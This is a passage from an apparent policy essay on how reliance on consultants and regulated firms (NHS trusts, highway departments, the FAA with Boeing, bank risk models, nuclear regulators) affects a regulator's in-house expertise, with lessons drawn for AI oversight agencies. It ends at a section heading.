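Grimpe and Kaiser (2010), in *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for a point at which firms outsource too much research. They used three waves of a German innovation survey, with 4,564 observations of 3,966 firms that had introduced new products. They compared each firm's spending on outsourced research, as a share of sales, with the share of its sales that came from products new to the market. The relationship was an inverted U, with the share of sales from these products higher at higher levels of outsourcing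 up to a peak, and lower beyond it.

For firms with no research of their own, the peak came when spending on outsourced research reached 87 percent of sales. Grimpe and Kaiser noted that firms rarely reach this peak. Among firms that outsourced, 90 percent spent no more than 4 percent of sales on it, and 99 percent no more than 38 percent. Their equation also included a squared term, which produces a peak whenever returns diminish, even if no firm has passed it. The data are therefore good evidence that each extra euro of outsourcing achieves less, but weak evidence that outsourcing eventually does harm.

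In-house research made outsourcing more effective, as absorptive capacity theory predicts, but it moved the peak only slightly, to 96 percent of sales for the 1 percent of firms that did the most research of their own. Working with many kinds of partners moved the peak more, from 64 to 95 percent in a separate estimate for the 10 percent of firms with the most varied partners. An agency might likewise get more from developers' material if it also works with universities and other governments.

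Grimpe and Kaiser gave three reasons why heavy outsourcing might do harm, and two apply well to an agency. Managing contractors takes up managers' attention, and staff who no longer do the work lose the unwritten knowledge they need to make sense of the results. The third reason, that competitors can buy the same knowledge, is irrelevant to an agency. Most of the firms appear only once in Grimpe and Kaiser's data, so the data cannot show a loss of unwritten knowledge as it happens.

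Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, studied banks and distinguished getting access to a technology from being able to integrate it into the business. Grimpe and Kaiser draw on her work to argue that outsourcing damages the ability to integrate technology, because a supplier can hand over documents much more easily than know-how.

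Reitzig and Wagner (2010) found that firms did worse in patent litigation the more they outsourced patent filing. They attributed part of this effect to forgetting, and found that firms could partly offset it by keeping some filing in-house. Testing a model helps an agency enforce rules about it, much as filing patents helps a firm litigate them. An agency that has stopped running evaluations may not find out how much it has forgotten until it has to defend a decision against a developer's experts.

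All of these firms had suppliers who worked for them, an advantage that an AI agency lacks. The Belgian and German studies also mainly measured sales of new products, which is not the outcome an agency needs. A firm can profit from working technology that it barely understands, but an agency has to find out whether the technology works, so buying in knowledge probably benefits agencies less than these studies suggest.

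### Information capture

An agency can also lose control of its decisions even while it still employs its experts. Regulatory capture occurs when special interests bend public decisions towards their own ends. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes a form that works through information. American law does little to filter what participants send to an agency that is writing rules, so they have reason to send too much rather than too little. A company that can afford to produce and keep up with thousands of technical pages may dominate the outcome, even if every page is accurate.

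The formula can illustrate how this differs from crowding out. Suppose an agency's fixed staff can do 20 units of work, and reading each 100 units of developers' material takes up 5 of them. Only the remaining units count as the agency's own work. With 100 units of material, it has 15 units left for testing and gains about 58 units of useful knowledge. With 200 units of material, useful knowledge rises to about 77. It falls to 65 at 300 and to zero at 400, when the staff spend all their time reading. This decline happens even though the agency has kept its whole budget and, at first, all of its skills.

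Overload and lost expertise need different remedies. Limits on length, standard formats and penalties for burying important results would help an overloaded agency, but not one that no longer has testers. More testers would help both, though a determined company could respond by sending more documents. Over time, an overloaded agency can also lose its expertise.

Regulatory capture can happen without bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article on technology and regulation, describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the difficulty of not deferring to companies' expertise as one reason to oppose a central government regulator. But a private overseer would need the same knowledge from the same companies,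 so the argument supports building independent expertise at least as much as moving oversight out of government.

Evidence of capture in AI policy is still mostly testimony. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and nine identified information management. The interviews show what informed people worry about, but not how often industry influence changed a decision. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government, which would also help keep outside knowledge from crowding out an agency's own.

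### When to expect each outcome

Whether developers' knowledge builds or replaces an agency's expertise should depend on five conditions, and outsiders can at least partly observe each of them.

| Condition | Expertise should grow if | Expertise should shrink if |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The budget rises when testers can achieve more | The budget covers a fixed output |
| Starting point | A working test team exists when the material arrives | Most staff only review documents |
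| Type of material | Developers provide raw transcripts and model access | Developers provide finished conclusions |
| Knowledge of gaps | Staff can name tests that a developer has left out | Staff learn of a test only when a developer mentions it |
| Use of time | Staff keep running their own tests | Reading takes over the time for testing |

Agencies will often meet only some of these conditions. The budget example suggests that funding can outweigh the rest, since even an agency that learns well will shrink if its ministry pays only for a fixed output. An agency that kept adding testers on such a budget would be evidence against that argument. Cohen and Levinthal's prediction would be in doubt if an agency's own testing dwindled despite a growing budget, an experienced team and full access to models.

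Staff numbers alone can't show whether developers' work has replaced an agency's own expertise, because a growing agency may be hiring people to read that work rather than do its own. The number of evaluations the agency designed itself is more informative. An interruption in the supply of developers' work would reveal even more, because an agency that had come to rely on it in place of its own work couldn't reach a judgement until the supply resumed.

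## What reliance on consultants has done to government bodies

AI agencies are too young to show whether years of outside help wear down an agency's own skills, but governments have bought advice from management consultants for decades. In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that this has weakened the state, because officials learn by doing a job and stop learning when consultants do it for them. Eventually, they argue, officials can neither do the work nor tell whether the consultants did it well, so they hire consultants again.

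If this is right, public bodies that rely heavily on consultants should get poor results, keep rehiring them and lose skilled staff. Researchers have tested the first two predictions on a large scale but have much less evidence about the loss of skilled staff.

### Costs and repeat hiring in English hospitals

The largest studies cover hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, followed almost every acute hospital trust in England from 2009-10 to 2012-13, starting with 128 trusts and ending with 120 after mergers. It counted only spending on advice about strategy, structure, management or operations, not audits or outsourced services. The average trust spent about £1.2 million a year on this advice. That would have paid for 20 managers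 or 35 senior nurses, according to *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS*, a University of Bristol briefing on the study.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured efficiency mainly with the Reference Cost Index, which compares a trust's costs with the national average for the same mix of treatments. A score of 110 means that a trust's unit costs are 10 percent above average. Their second measure was a trust's total spending divided by its number of beds. They estimated how both measures varied with spending on consultants. They controlled for each trust's efficiency in the previous year, size, number of sites, teaching status, legal autonomy, patient admissions per employee and share of empty beds, as well as local competition and prices.

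Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient on both measures. Kirkpatrick and colleagues put the average loss at about £10,600 a year per trust, on top of the fees. They found no significant effect on patients' experience of treatment. Some trusts did benefit. A third of those in the top quarter for consultancy spending made moderate efficiency gains.

The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Kirkpatrick and colleagues report that each £100,000 of consulting went with a rise of 0.1 points on the cost index and of about £880 in total costs. But the trusts spent roughly £39 billion in 2012-13, or about £325 million each, and 0.1 percent of that is £325,000, far more than £880. The two estimates would be much closer if the £880 were a cost per bed, the unit of the second measure, but the study describes it as a total. It would also be surprising for £100,000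 of advice to add £325,000 in costs, which suggests that something else was raising both costs and the use of consultants.

In a reply printed with an article by Sturdy and Kirkpatrick, the chief executive of the Management Consultancies Association, the industry's trade body, argued that trusts in financial difficulty are more likely to seek outside help. If so, inefficiency leads to consulting rather than the other way round.

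Kirkpatrick and colleagues anticipated this objection. They controlled for past efficiency and also tested whether consulting and inefficiency predicted each other. One year's consulting predicted the next year's inefficiency, but inefficiency did not significantly predict spending on consultants.

These checks make reverse causation less likely but don't rule it out. Managers who see a building project going wrong may hire consultants a year before the problem appears in the accounts, and the consultants will then seem to have caused it. Later work by the same team (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, *Beyond hollowing out*) also weakens the last check. In some of its models, which cover a slightly longer period, less efficient trusts spent more on consultants, by 1.5 to 4 percent for each extra point on the cost index.

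In the team's follow-up to the first study, trusts that had used consultants heavily in the past kept doing so, although their efficiency had not improved, according to the researchers' own summary, PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit* (2021). Outsourcing and private financing of hospital buildings also had worse results when consultants advised the trusts on them.

According to the summary, efficiency was 3.5 to 8 percent lower, depending on the measure. Sturdy and Kirkpatrick attribute the same range to the first study. The figure is hard to use because neither account states how much consulting it corresponds to.

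The researchers see the repeat hiring as a sign that consulting creates its own demand. According to the University of Bristol's *Research finds NHS’ use of management consultants is a harmful habit*, heavy users of consultants also made more use of outsourcing and private finance. Such contracts run for many years, and an NHS trust might need advice throughout, so repeat hiring could reflect a lasting need as well as a habit.

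The two studies measured efficiency and repeat hiring, not in-house skill. A trust could do badly on both measures even if its managers were as capable as before. It could also rehire consultants because its managers had forgotten how to do the work, but these data cannot distinguish that from the other explanations.

### Whether consultants replaced managers

*Beyond hollowing out* comes closer to testing the loss of expertise. It covers an average of 125 trusts a year from 2008-09 to 2013-14 and examines whether spending on consultants reduced the share of managers in a trust's workforce. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found no such effect and concluded that their evidence challenges the hollowing-out thesis.

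This conclusion is too strong, because the estimate is very imprecise. Managers made up 2.2 percent of the average trust's staff. In the model, multiplying consulting spending by 2.7 lowers that share by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.9 points. The data are therefore consistent with no effect, but also with the loss of every manager. The study also counted managers without assessing their abilities. A trust can keep all its managers while they gradually shift from planning projects to supervising consultants who plan them.

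The study found that trusts with proportionally more managers spent more on consultants, which counts against the idea that trusts hire consultants because they are short of managers. But trusts spent less on consultants when more of their managers did similar work in-house, such as planning and redesigning how the organisation runs. These managers may have made consultants unnecessary, or resisted hiring them to protect their own position.

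Similarly, hiring more policy officials could increase an AI agency's demand for developers' briefings, while hiring people who can test models could reduce it.

### What consultants offer a government

*Lessons learned* (2025), a review by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found that the British government cannot tell whether using consultants has reduced its expertise, because it records what it spends on them but not how it uses them. The amount spent is also uncertain. Treasury data put central government's bill at £1.36 billion in 2022-23, while procurement software used by the government's buying agency puts it at £2.23 billion. Poor data also prevent departments from seeing which skills gaps they repeatedly pay consultants to fill.

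Officials who hire consultants mostly like the results. In the National Audit Office's survey, 86 percent called consultants' contribution valuable, including 40 percent who called it extremely valuable. But only 48 people answered, and three-quarters of them worked in commercial roles such as procurement, so many were in effect rating their own purchases. The question covered the value of consultants' work, not whether civil servants learned from it.

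Departments still have good reasons to use consultants. Some skills are too specialised to justify a full-time post, and a new programme may need more people than the civil service can recruit quickly. Consultants can also bring experience from other organisations that have faced the same problem.

One of the review's cases closely resembles the position of a new AI agency. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had to set up the Building Safety Regulator but lacked the staff and skills. It included a consulting firm fully in the programme team and its governance, and found that the shared mission made the consultants willing to do more than their contract required. The consultants helped create a public body with its own powers, which is hard to describe as hollowing out. However, the evidence for success comes from the client and the firm, and the review does not report whether the regulator's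 staff could do the consultants' work after they left.

Teams that mix consultants and civil servants, which the review calls blended teams, give officials a chance to learn on the job. But some operate as two separate teams, with different managers and even different technology. Officials often leave the handover of knowledge until the end of a contract, when everyone is already thinking about the next problem. Consultants may also want to protect their methods, and officials who do learn them may move to another job. Of the 44 officials who told the National Audit Office what had made a past project succeed, 18 mentioned a clear scope and only nine mentioned the transfer of skills.

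In several cases, the government had weakened its own expertise before it hired consultants. Departments told the National Audit Office that limits on pay and hiring made it hard to recruit and keep skilled staff, and that they sometimes filled the gaps with consultants. In 2021 the Cabinet Office set up an in-house consultancy, which grew to between 70 and 100 people and ran a platform for sharing what departments had learned from consultants. The Cabinet Office closed it in January 2023 to reduce the number of civil servants, so officials lost both the alternative to outside consultants and the platform. The Cabinet Office also withdrew its central controls on consultancy spending that year.

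Expertise can also go unused because few people know about it. In 2026 researchers found in-house consultancy teams throughout the NHS, many of them little known outside their own organisation, according to the University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy*. Hospitals may therefore pay for advice that another part of the health service could provide.

The National Audit Office advises departments to train and retain specialists, and to avoid hiring consultants repeatedly for the same task. It says contracts should specify which skills civil servants will learn, and the teaching should continue throughout the project. It also wants departments to act as an "intelligent client", more often called an intelligent customer, which means having enough in-house expertise to specify, question and judge the work others do for them.

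Australia has defined core work that only its own civil servants should do. The Australian Public Service had 18,747 more permanent staff in 2024 than in 2023, and 2,285 fewer temporary ones. These figures show that a government can reverse its reliance on outside labour, though it will take longer to find out whether the new staff have the skills the government lacked.

### What lost engineers cost

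Road building provides better evidence about expertise, because the effects of poor planning and supervision can be seen in the price. American state transportation departments plan and oversee highway repairs, and private contractors carry them out. For *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024) surveyed officials and contractors across the 50 states about a standard job, resurfacing five miles of flat two-lane road. They compared the answers with what states had paid for resurfacing.

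The survey suggests how a shortage of engineers raises costs, and the states' costs are consistent with this explanation. A department without enough experienced engineers pays consultants to draw up its plans, or has overworked staff do it, and the plans lack detail. Contractors bid more to cover the risk of surprises. When the work differs from the plan, the department has to negotiate a change order, which alters the job and usually its price.

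| Difference between states | Difference in resurfacing cost |
|---|---|
| One more change order expected per project | $25,000 more per lane-mile |
| Concern about consultant costs higher by one standard deviation | Almost 20 percent more |
| Staff rated as average rather than moderately good | Almost 30 percent more |
| Highway employees per resident higher by one standard deviation | 16 percent less |

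A standard deviation measures how much the states typically differ. As Liscow and colleagues acknowledge, these findings are correlations, and a state with badly run finances might have both weak staffing and expensive roads for that reason. The ratings of staff and consultants are also opinions. Still, officials and contractors largely agree, even though they have different interests. In *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?* (Liscow 2026), 88 percent of officials were concerned about understaffing and 64 percent about outsourcing. Among contractors, who have to build from the plans, the figures were 59 and 78 percent.

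California's records identify the engineer in charge of each project. Using these records, Liscow and colleagues estimated that replacing a construction engineer at the 95th percentile for costs with a median one would save about $220,000 on an average project. In later work, the team found that costs rise by 4.5 percent when an extra 1 percent of the state's engineers retire, Liscow told Statecraft. The team estimated that keeping those engineers would avoid costs equal to six times their pay and benefits.

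Retirements are more convincing evidence than differences between states, since people retire largely because of their age, not because roads have become expensive. They show that a public body can lose a great deal when experienced staff leave, even when private firms do the construction. They do not show that consultants drove the engineers out. More likely, departments lost engineers first and then turned to consultants, whose work the remaining staff had less time to check.

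In American rail, too, consultants now commonly manage metro projects, even at large agencies. Agencies that built metro systems in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s often had hundreds of their own engineers and project managers, and tunnelled lines completed in the 1990s cost much closer to international levels than recent ones do, according to the Institute for Progress' *Put transit staff in charge of their own projects*.

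The Transit Costs Project (2023), a research group at New York University, describes a wider change that began in Britain, Hong Kong and Singapore in the 1990s. Public bodies that had supervised contractors themselves came to use consultants more, and costs rose sharply over the same period. Public bodies also moved to fixed-price contracts, combined design with construction and shifted risk to private firms, so the timing alone cannot show which change raised costs.

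Transit costs have other causes too, as New York shows. The project found that tunnelling crews on the Second Avenue Subway had 46 people per shift, and it proposed cutting that to 30. The line is the most expensive subway in the world per kilometre, according to *The New York Case Study Report*, which draws on a database of more than 900 projects.

Boston's transit agency is a clearer example of an agency that could not supervise its suppliers. NOTUS reported that four to six agency employees initially ran the Green Line extension, a multibillion-dollar project. The agency later built a team of 83. It also simplified the stations, so the larger team does not fully explain the project's recovery. But six people, however capable, could not have checked the work of all the firms involved.

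### When an adviser also serves those affected

Consultants can also harm a government when they work for companies that its decisions affect. The best-known recent case involved the Australian branch of PwC, an accounting and consulting firm. The Australian Treasury consulted Peter Collins, a tax partner at the firm, about planned laws to stop multinationals from avoiding tax. Collins signed agreements to keep the plans confidential, but he shared the plans with colleagues, and PwC used the information to offer multinationals ways around the new rules.

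Australia's Tax Practitioners Board banned Collins from practising as a tax agent for two years, and the ban became public in January 2023. The scandal grew when the Senate published internal emails, and PwC sold its Australian government consulting business for one dollar.

The Treasury had consulted Collins because PwC knew how multinationals arranged their taxes. Multinationals paid PwC for the same knowledge, and early knowledge of the law made the firm's advice to them more valuable. The Treasury would have needed less outside advice if it had employed more tax experts, but no government can write a workable tax law without talking to people who know how companies will respond.

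The case also shows that information can leak from a government to the companies it oversees. If an AI agency asks developers to comment on a draft evaluation, it gets useful criticism but also lets them prepare their models for the test.

The incentives behind such conflicts are hard to remove. Consulting firms mostly reward staff for selling work, whether or not the client needs it, according to the University of Bristol's *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector*. Clients often prefer secrecy as well, because publicity might expose their own mistakes.

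### How a developer differs from a consultant

Unlike a consultant, an AI developer isn't paid by the agency for its safety knowledge, so it has no fees to gain from keeping the agency dependent. Any repeat hiring that results from consultants' sales efforts should therefore have no close equivalent in AI. Some developers may prefer a competent agency, because its approval would mean more to customers. But free help attracts less scrutiny. British departments are expected to get a minister's approval for consultancy contracts worth more than £600,000 or lasting more than nine months, whereas relying on a developer's free report involves no contract to approve. Without a contract, an agency also can't require the developer to train its staff or withhold payment for poor work.

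An AI developer advises the same regulator that judges it, whereas most consultants have no stake in which answer a client reaches, as long as it hires them again. The PwC affair was a scandal because the firm secretly served the other side. In AI, the same conflict of interest is normal and public. Officials know a developer wants its model to pass, so they can treat its evidence with suspicion, but they need their own testers to tell which results to doubt.

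The biggest difference between relying on consultants and relying on AI developers is that no rival developer can supply the same knowledge. A highway department that distrusts a consultant's plan can send another firm, or its own engineers, to inspect the same road. An AI agency can ask a second developer about testing methods, but that company has never seen the first one's training data, usage logs or unreleased models. Independent evaluators can supply some of this knowledge if the developer or the law gives them access. A state that has lost its road engineers can, with enough money and time, hire others and regain control of its projects, but an AI agency that hires excellent testers still needs access to the developer's models.

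## Regulators that relied on the technical work of the firms they oversaw

Some regulators rely on the firms they oversee, rather than on consultants working for the government, to check designs against safety rules or estimate how risky loans are. Aviation and banking regulators have done this long enough to provide good evidence of what can go wrong. Nuclear regulators also use their operators' engineering work, but international standards call for them to keep enough expertise to judge it.

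### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has to approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers. For more than 50 years it has delegated part of this work to manufacturers, whose engineers know their own aircraft best. Under a system the FAA set up in 2005, Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 of its own employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Boeing's share of the work grew during the 737 MAX project, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

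The FAA could still audit this work, but it had few people to do so. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and six were senior engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). This panel, which had members from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA, examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft's flight controls, at the FAA's request. It found that the office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new to the work.

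The 2005 system also made it harder for engineers to raise concerns. Before then, the FAA appointed company engineers individually, and each had a contact at the agency. Under the new system, a Boeing engineer had to try to settle a concern inside the company first.

The most important concern was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On one flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots could not recover, and all 346 people on the two flights died.

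FAA officials knew that MCAS existed. Boeing told the House committee that it had disclosed the system by name many times and described it as new. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing's certification documents would not have shown the FAA's technical staff which signals MCAS used or how much control it had. Boeing had spread the description across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, which omitted important assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design.

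Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then in March 2016 gave it more authority to move the tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved this did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

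### Why the FAA missed the problem

Boeing withheld a test result that should have changed the FAA's view. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the outcome as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the result in at least six internal Boeing documents. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. No rule required them to. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA also approved a 2013 plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff had agreed on the plan because calling MCAS new might lead to "greater certification and training impact".

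However, the FAA could have questioned the assumed reaction time without seeing Boeing's test. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to react than assumed in official guidance, even when they expected a problem. The FAA's own studies of private pilots found delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. The panel traced one of the agency's assumptions, a three-second reaction time, to guidance from 1968 and could not tell what evidence supported it. The FAA's certification staff included very few specialists in how people interact with machines. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the agency failed at the first step, recognising the value of outside knowledge, even though the knowledge was public and some of it was its own.

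The panel also thought the FAA's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess the aircraft because they were not involved enough in the work, which is how crowding out would begin. The House committee went further and concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the agency's oversight. Neither investigation compared the engineers' skills before and after 2005, so the FAA may have had too few experienced people all along.

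More expertise alone would not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the experts they had. The House committee describes two cases in which managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an FAA survey from 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered the survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39 percent of responding employees who represented the FAA perceived undue pressure.

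These failures need different remedies. A duty to disclose would have given the FAA the simulator result, but not staff who understood it or managers willing to act on it. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief on AI regulation, offers the explanation that Boeing was in effect regulating itself. That leaves out the FAA's own choices, since the agency originally kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS and later handed it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer.

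### Reforms and the case for delegation

After the crashes, the FAA appointed an independent team of safety and flight-test experts to evaluate Boeing's redesign of MCAS, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes. Congress changed the permanent certification system through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. If a system can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, the manufacturer must now tell the FAA how it works and how it might fail. The FAA must approve each new manufacturer employee who will represent it, and must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on critical features.

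The law deals more directly with withheld information than with pressure. In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the management of its FAA representatives, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The accident exposed a weakness in how the FAA monitored Boeing's factories, though it does not directly test the certification reforms because the fault was in manufacturing. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency's approach had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

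Despite all this, the FAA still delegates work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume some of the final safety sign-offs on individual MAX and 787 aircraft, which the agency had taken back after the MAX crashes and later production problems. The two now alternate weeks, so FAA inspectors keep doing the work themselves and can compare their findings with Boeing's.

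Aviation regulators have good reasons to keep delegating certification work to manufacturers. Most already do, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA would have had to hire hundreds of specialists to do all of Boeing's delegated work itself, and many of them could have come only from Boeing.

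Most delegated work appears to have caused no harm. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. This record is limited evidence for delegation, because pilots, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers also contributed to it, and the FAA had approved many of the aircraft designs under earlier arrangements. It also excludes the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad. Those crashes show how delegation can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because investigators study disasters far more closely than approvals that went well.

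### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking offers better evidence on frequency, because researchers can compare thousands of risk estimates with actual outcomes. Regulators require banks to hold capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Before 2007, German banks held roughly the same capital against loans to safe and risky companies, which gave them a reason to prefer risky borrowers, who paid more interest. The international agreement Basel II let large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement.

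A lower estimate saves the bank money. The table applies the Basel II formula to a €100 million loan to a large company. It assumes that the loan lasts two and a half years and that the bank would lose 45 percent of it in a default.

| Estimated chance of default within a year | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | €5.6 million |
| 1 percent | €7.4 million |
| 1.5 percent | €8.4 million |
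| 2 percent | €9.2 million |

Supervisors had to approve a bank's models and could later compare predictions with defaults, but this comparison is of limited use for a single bank. Suppose a bank with 400 loans estimates a 1 percent annual chance of default when the true figure is 1.5 percent. The supervisor expects four defaults in a year and will typically see about six. But a bank with an accurate estimate of 1 percent would have six or more defaults in about one year out of five, even if defaults were independent. With 10,000 loans, the supervisor would expect 100 defaults and see about 150, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But defaults also cluster in recessions, so a bank can blame a bad year on the economy.

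Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, avoided much of this problem by studying loan-level data from many German banks. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. There is no obvious reason for honest forecasting errors to follow a bank's financial interest, so this pattern is strong evidence that banks slanted their estimates.

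A 2014 working paper, also called *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. For the loan in the table, a bank that estimated a default rate of 1 percent when the true rate was 1.5 or 2 percent would hold about 13 to 20 percent too little capital.

German banks moved to the model-based rules in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. This comparison helps separate the effect of the rules from that of the 2008 financial crisis, which could explain part of the gap because it made many forecasts look too optimistic. Loans under the model-based rules had higher default rates and losses but lower capital requirements. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known about the extra risk when they set prices, even though it did not appear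 in the estimates they gave the regulator.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found similar behaviour in the United States without having to wait for defaults. They compared banks' separate risk estimates for large loans that several banks had made jointly to the same borrower, so differences between the estimates could not come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a lower capital requirement, tended to report lower risk.

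Together, the two studies are the best available measurement of how far a firm slants its own assessment when a regulator relies on it. They also show that even a modest slant can matter. A supervisor's first check would have caught a bank that reported no risk, but a discrepancy of half a percentage point could pass as a difference of professional opinion.

Regulators responded by checking more themselves and relying less on banks' estimates. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank inspected models at 65 large banks and made more than 5,800 findings. Its decisions raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base capital requirements, by about €275 billion, or 12 percent for the models under review. National supervisors had already approved the same models, so a more thorough check by people with the right expertise made a large difference.

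The later Basel III rules also limit how much a bank can gain from its models. In the European Union in 2026, a bank cannot use its models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 55 percent of what standard rules would give. This minimum will rise to 72.5 percent in 2030, when the limit is fully phased in. The limit works even if the supervisor cannot find the flaw in a model.

In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, Behn and colleagues argued that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further complexity. Their data partly support this, since loans under the older, simpler rules defaulted less. But simple rules bring back the original problem of banks holding similar capital against safe and risky loans. The published version of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* concludes more narrowly that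 sophisticated rules can have undesired effects when regulators struggle to deal with strategic misbehaviour. The European Central Bank's inspections suggest that supervisors can detect more of this misbehaviour if they invest in detection.

### Nuclear regulators and the intelligent customer

Nuclear operators also produce most of the evidence about their own safety. They analyse how a reactor could fail and explain to the regulator why the risk is acceptable. The difference is that nuclear standards specify how much the regulator must be able to do for itself.

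The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards for its member states. Its *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016) allows a regulator to take outside expert advice but holds it responsible for its decisions. The regulator must have enough core competence to make informed decisions. It must also be able to assess both the advice it receives and the information that operators submit, so hiring a consultant to check an operator's work is not enough.

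Britain applies a similar idea to the operators themselves. Lord Rothschild proposed an early version in his 1971 report on government research, in which departments would commission research as customers and have chief scientists who could advise them on what to buy. The idea became important in the nuclear industry in the 1990s, as operators contracted out more of their work. In 1998 safety regulators audited Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, after a digger cut a power cable there. They found that the site's operator, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, depended too much on contractors and had weakened its own technical base.

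In its guidance, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation now expects every operator to be an "intelligent customer", which includes understanding why it needs a contractor. Operators must also keep adequate staff as a condition of their licence, so an inspector can intervene when expertise is declining, without waiting for an accident.

Nuclear safety rules protect an operator's expertise better than the regulator's, because no one licenses the regulator the way it licenses operators. IAEA standards do not automatically bind member states, and the agency reviews a national regulator only when the country invites it.

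There is little evidence that the rules work. Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for a useful comparison between countries that follow the standard closely and those that do not, and the IAEA's reviews mainly cover laws, staffing and procedures. The best evidence is individual cases in which a regulator found a serious problem in a company's design.

In 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators jointly objected to the control systems of the EPR, a new French reactor. The systems that ran the reactor in normal operation were too closely connected to those meant to protect it in an emergency, so one failure might affect both. The manufacturer, Areva, had to change the design, and the British version gained a backup that did not depend on computers. The regulators relied on Areva's documents but reached a conclusion that Areva had not. They also found the problem before the reactor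 was running, whereas the FAA learned how MCAS could fail only after people had died. It is less clear whether the competence rules were responsible, since all three countries had experienced nuclear regulators anyway.

Japan's regulators failed before the Fukushima accident of 2011. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal procedures continued. In 2012 an independent commission of the Japanese parliament linked the regulators' lack of expertise to their capture by the industry. The IAEA had published the first edition of its current standard only months before the accident, so Fukushima is weak evidence about whether that standard works. It does show that a country with a large nuclear industry and many qualified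 engineers can still have a regulator that defers to operators.

Japan set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012. In 2014, the government merged the separate organisation that had provided technical support to the old regulator into the new one, because it had decided that a regulator needed its experts on its own staff.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

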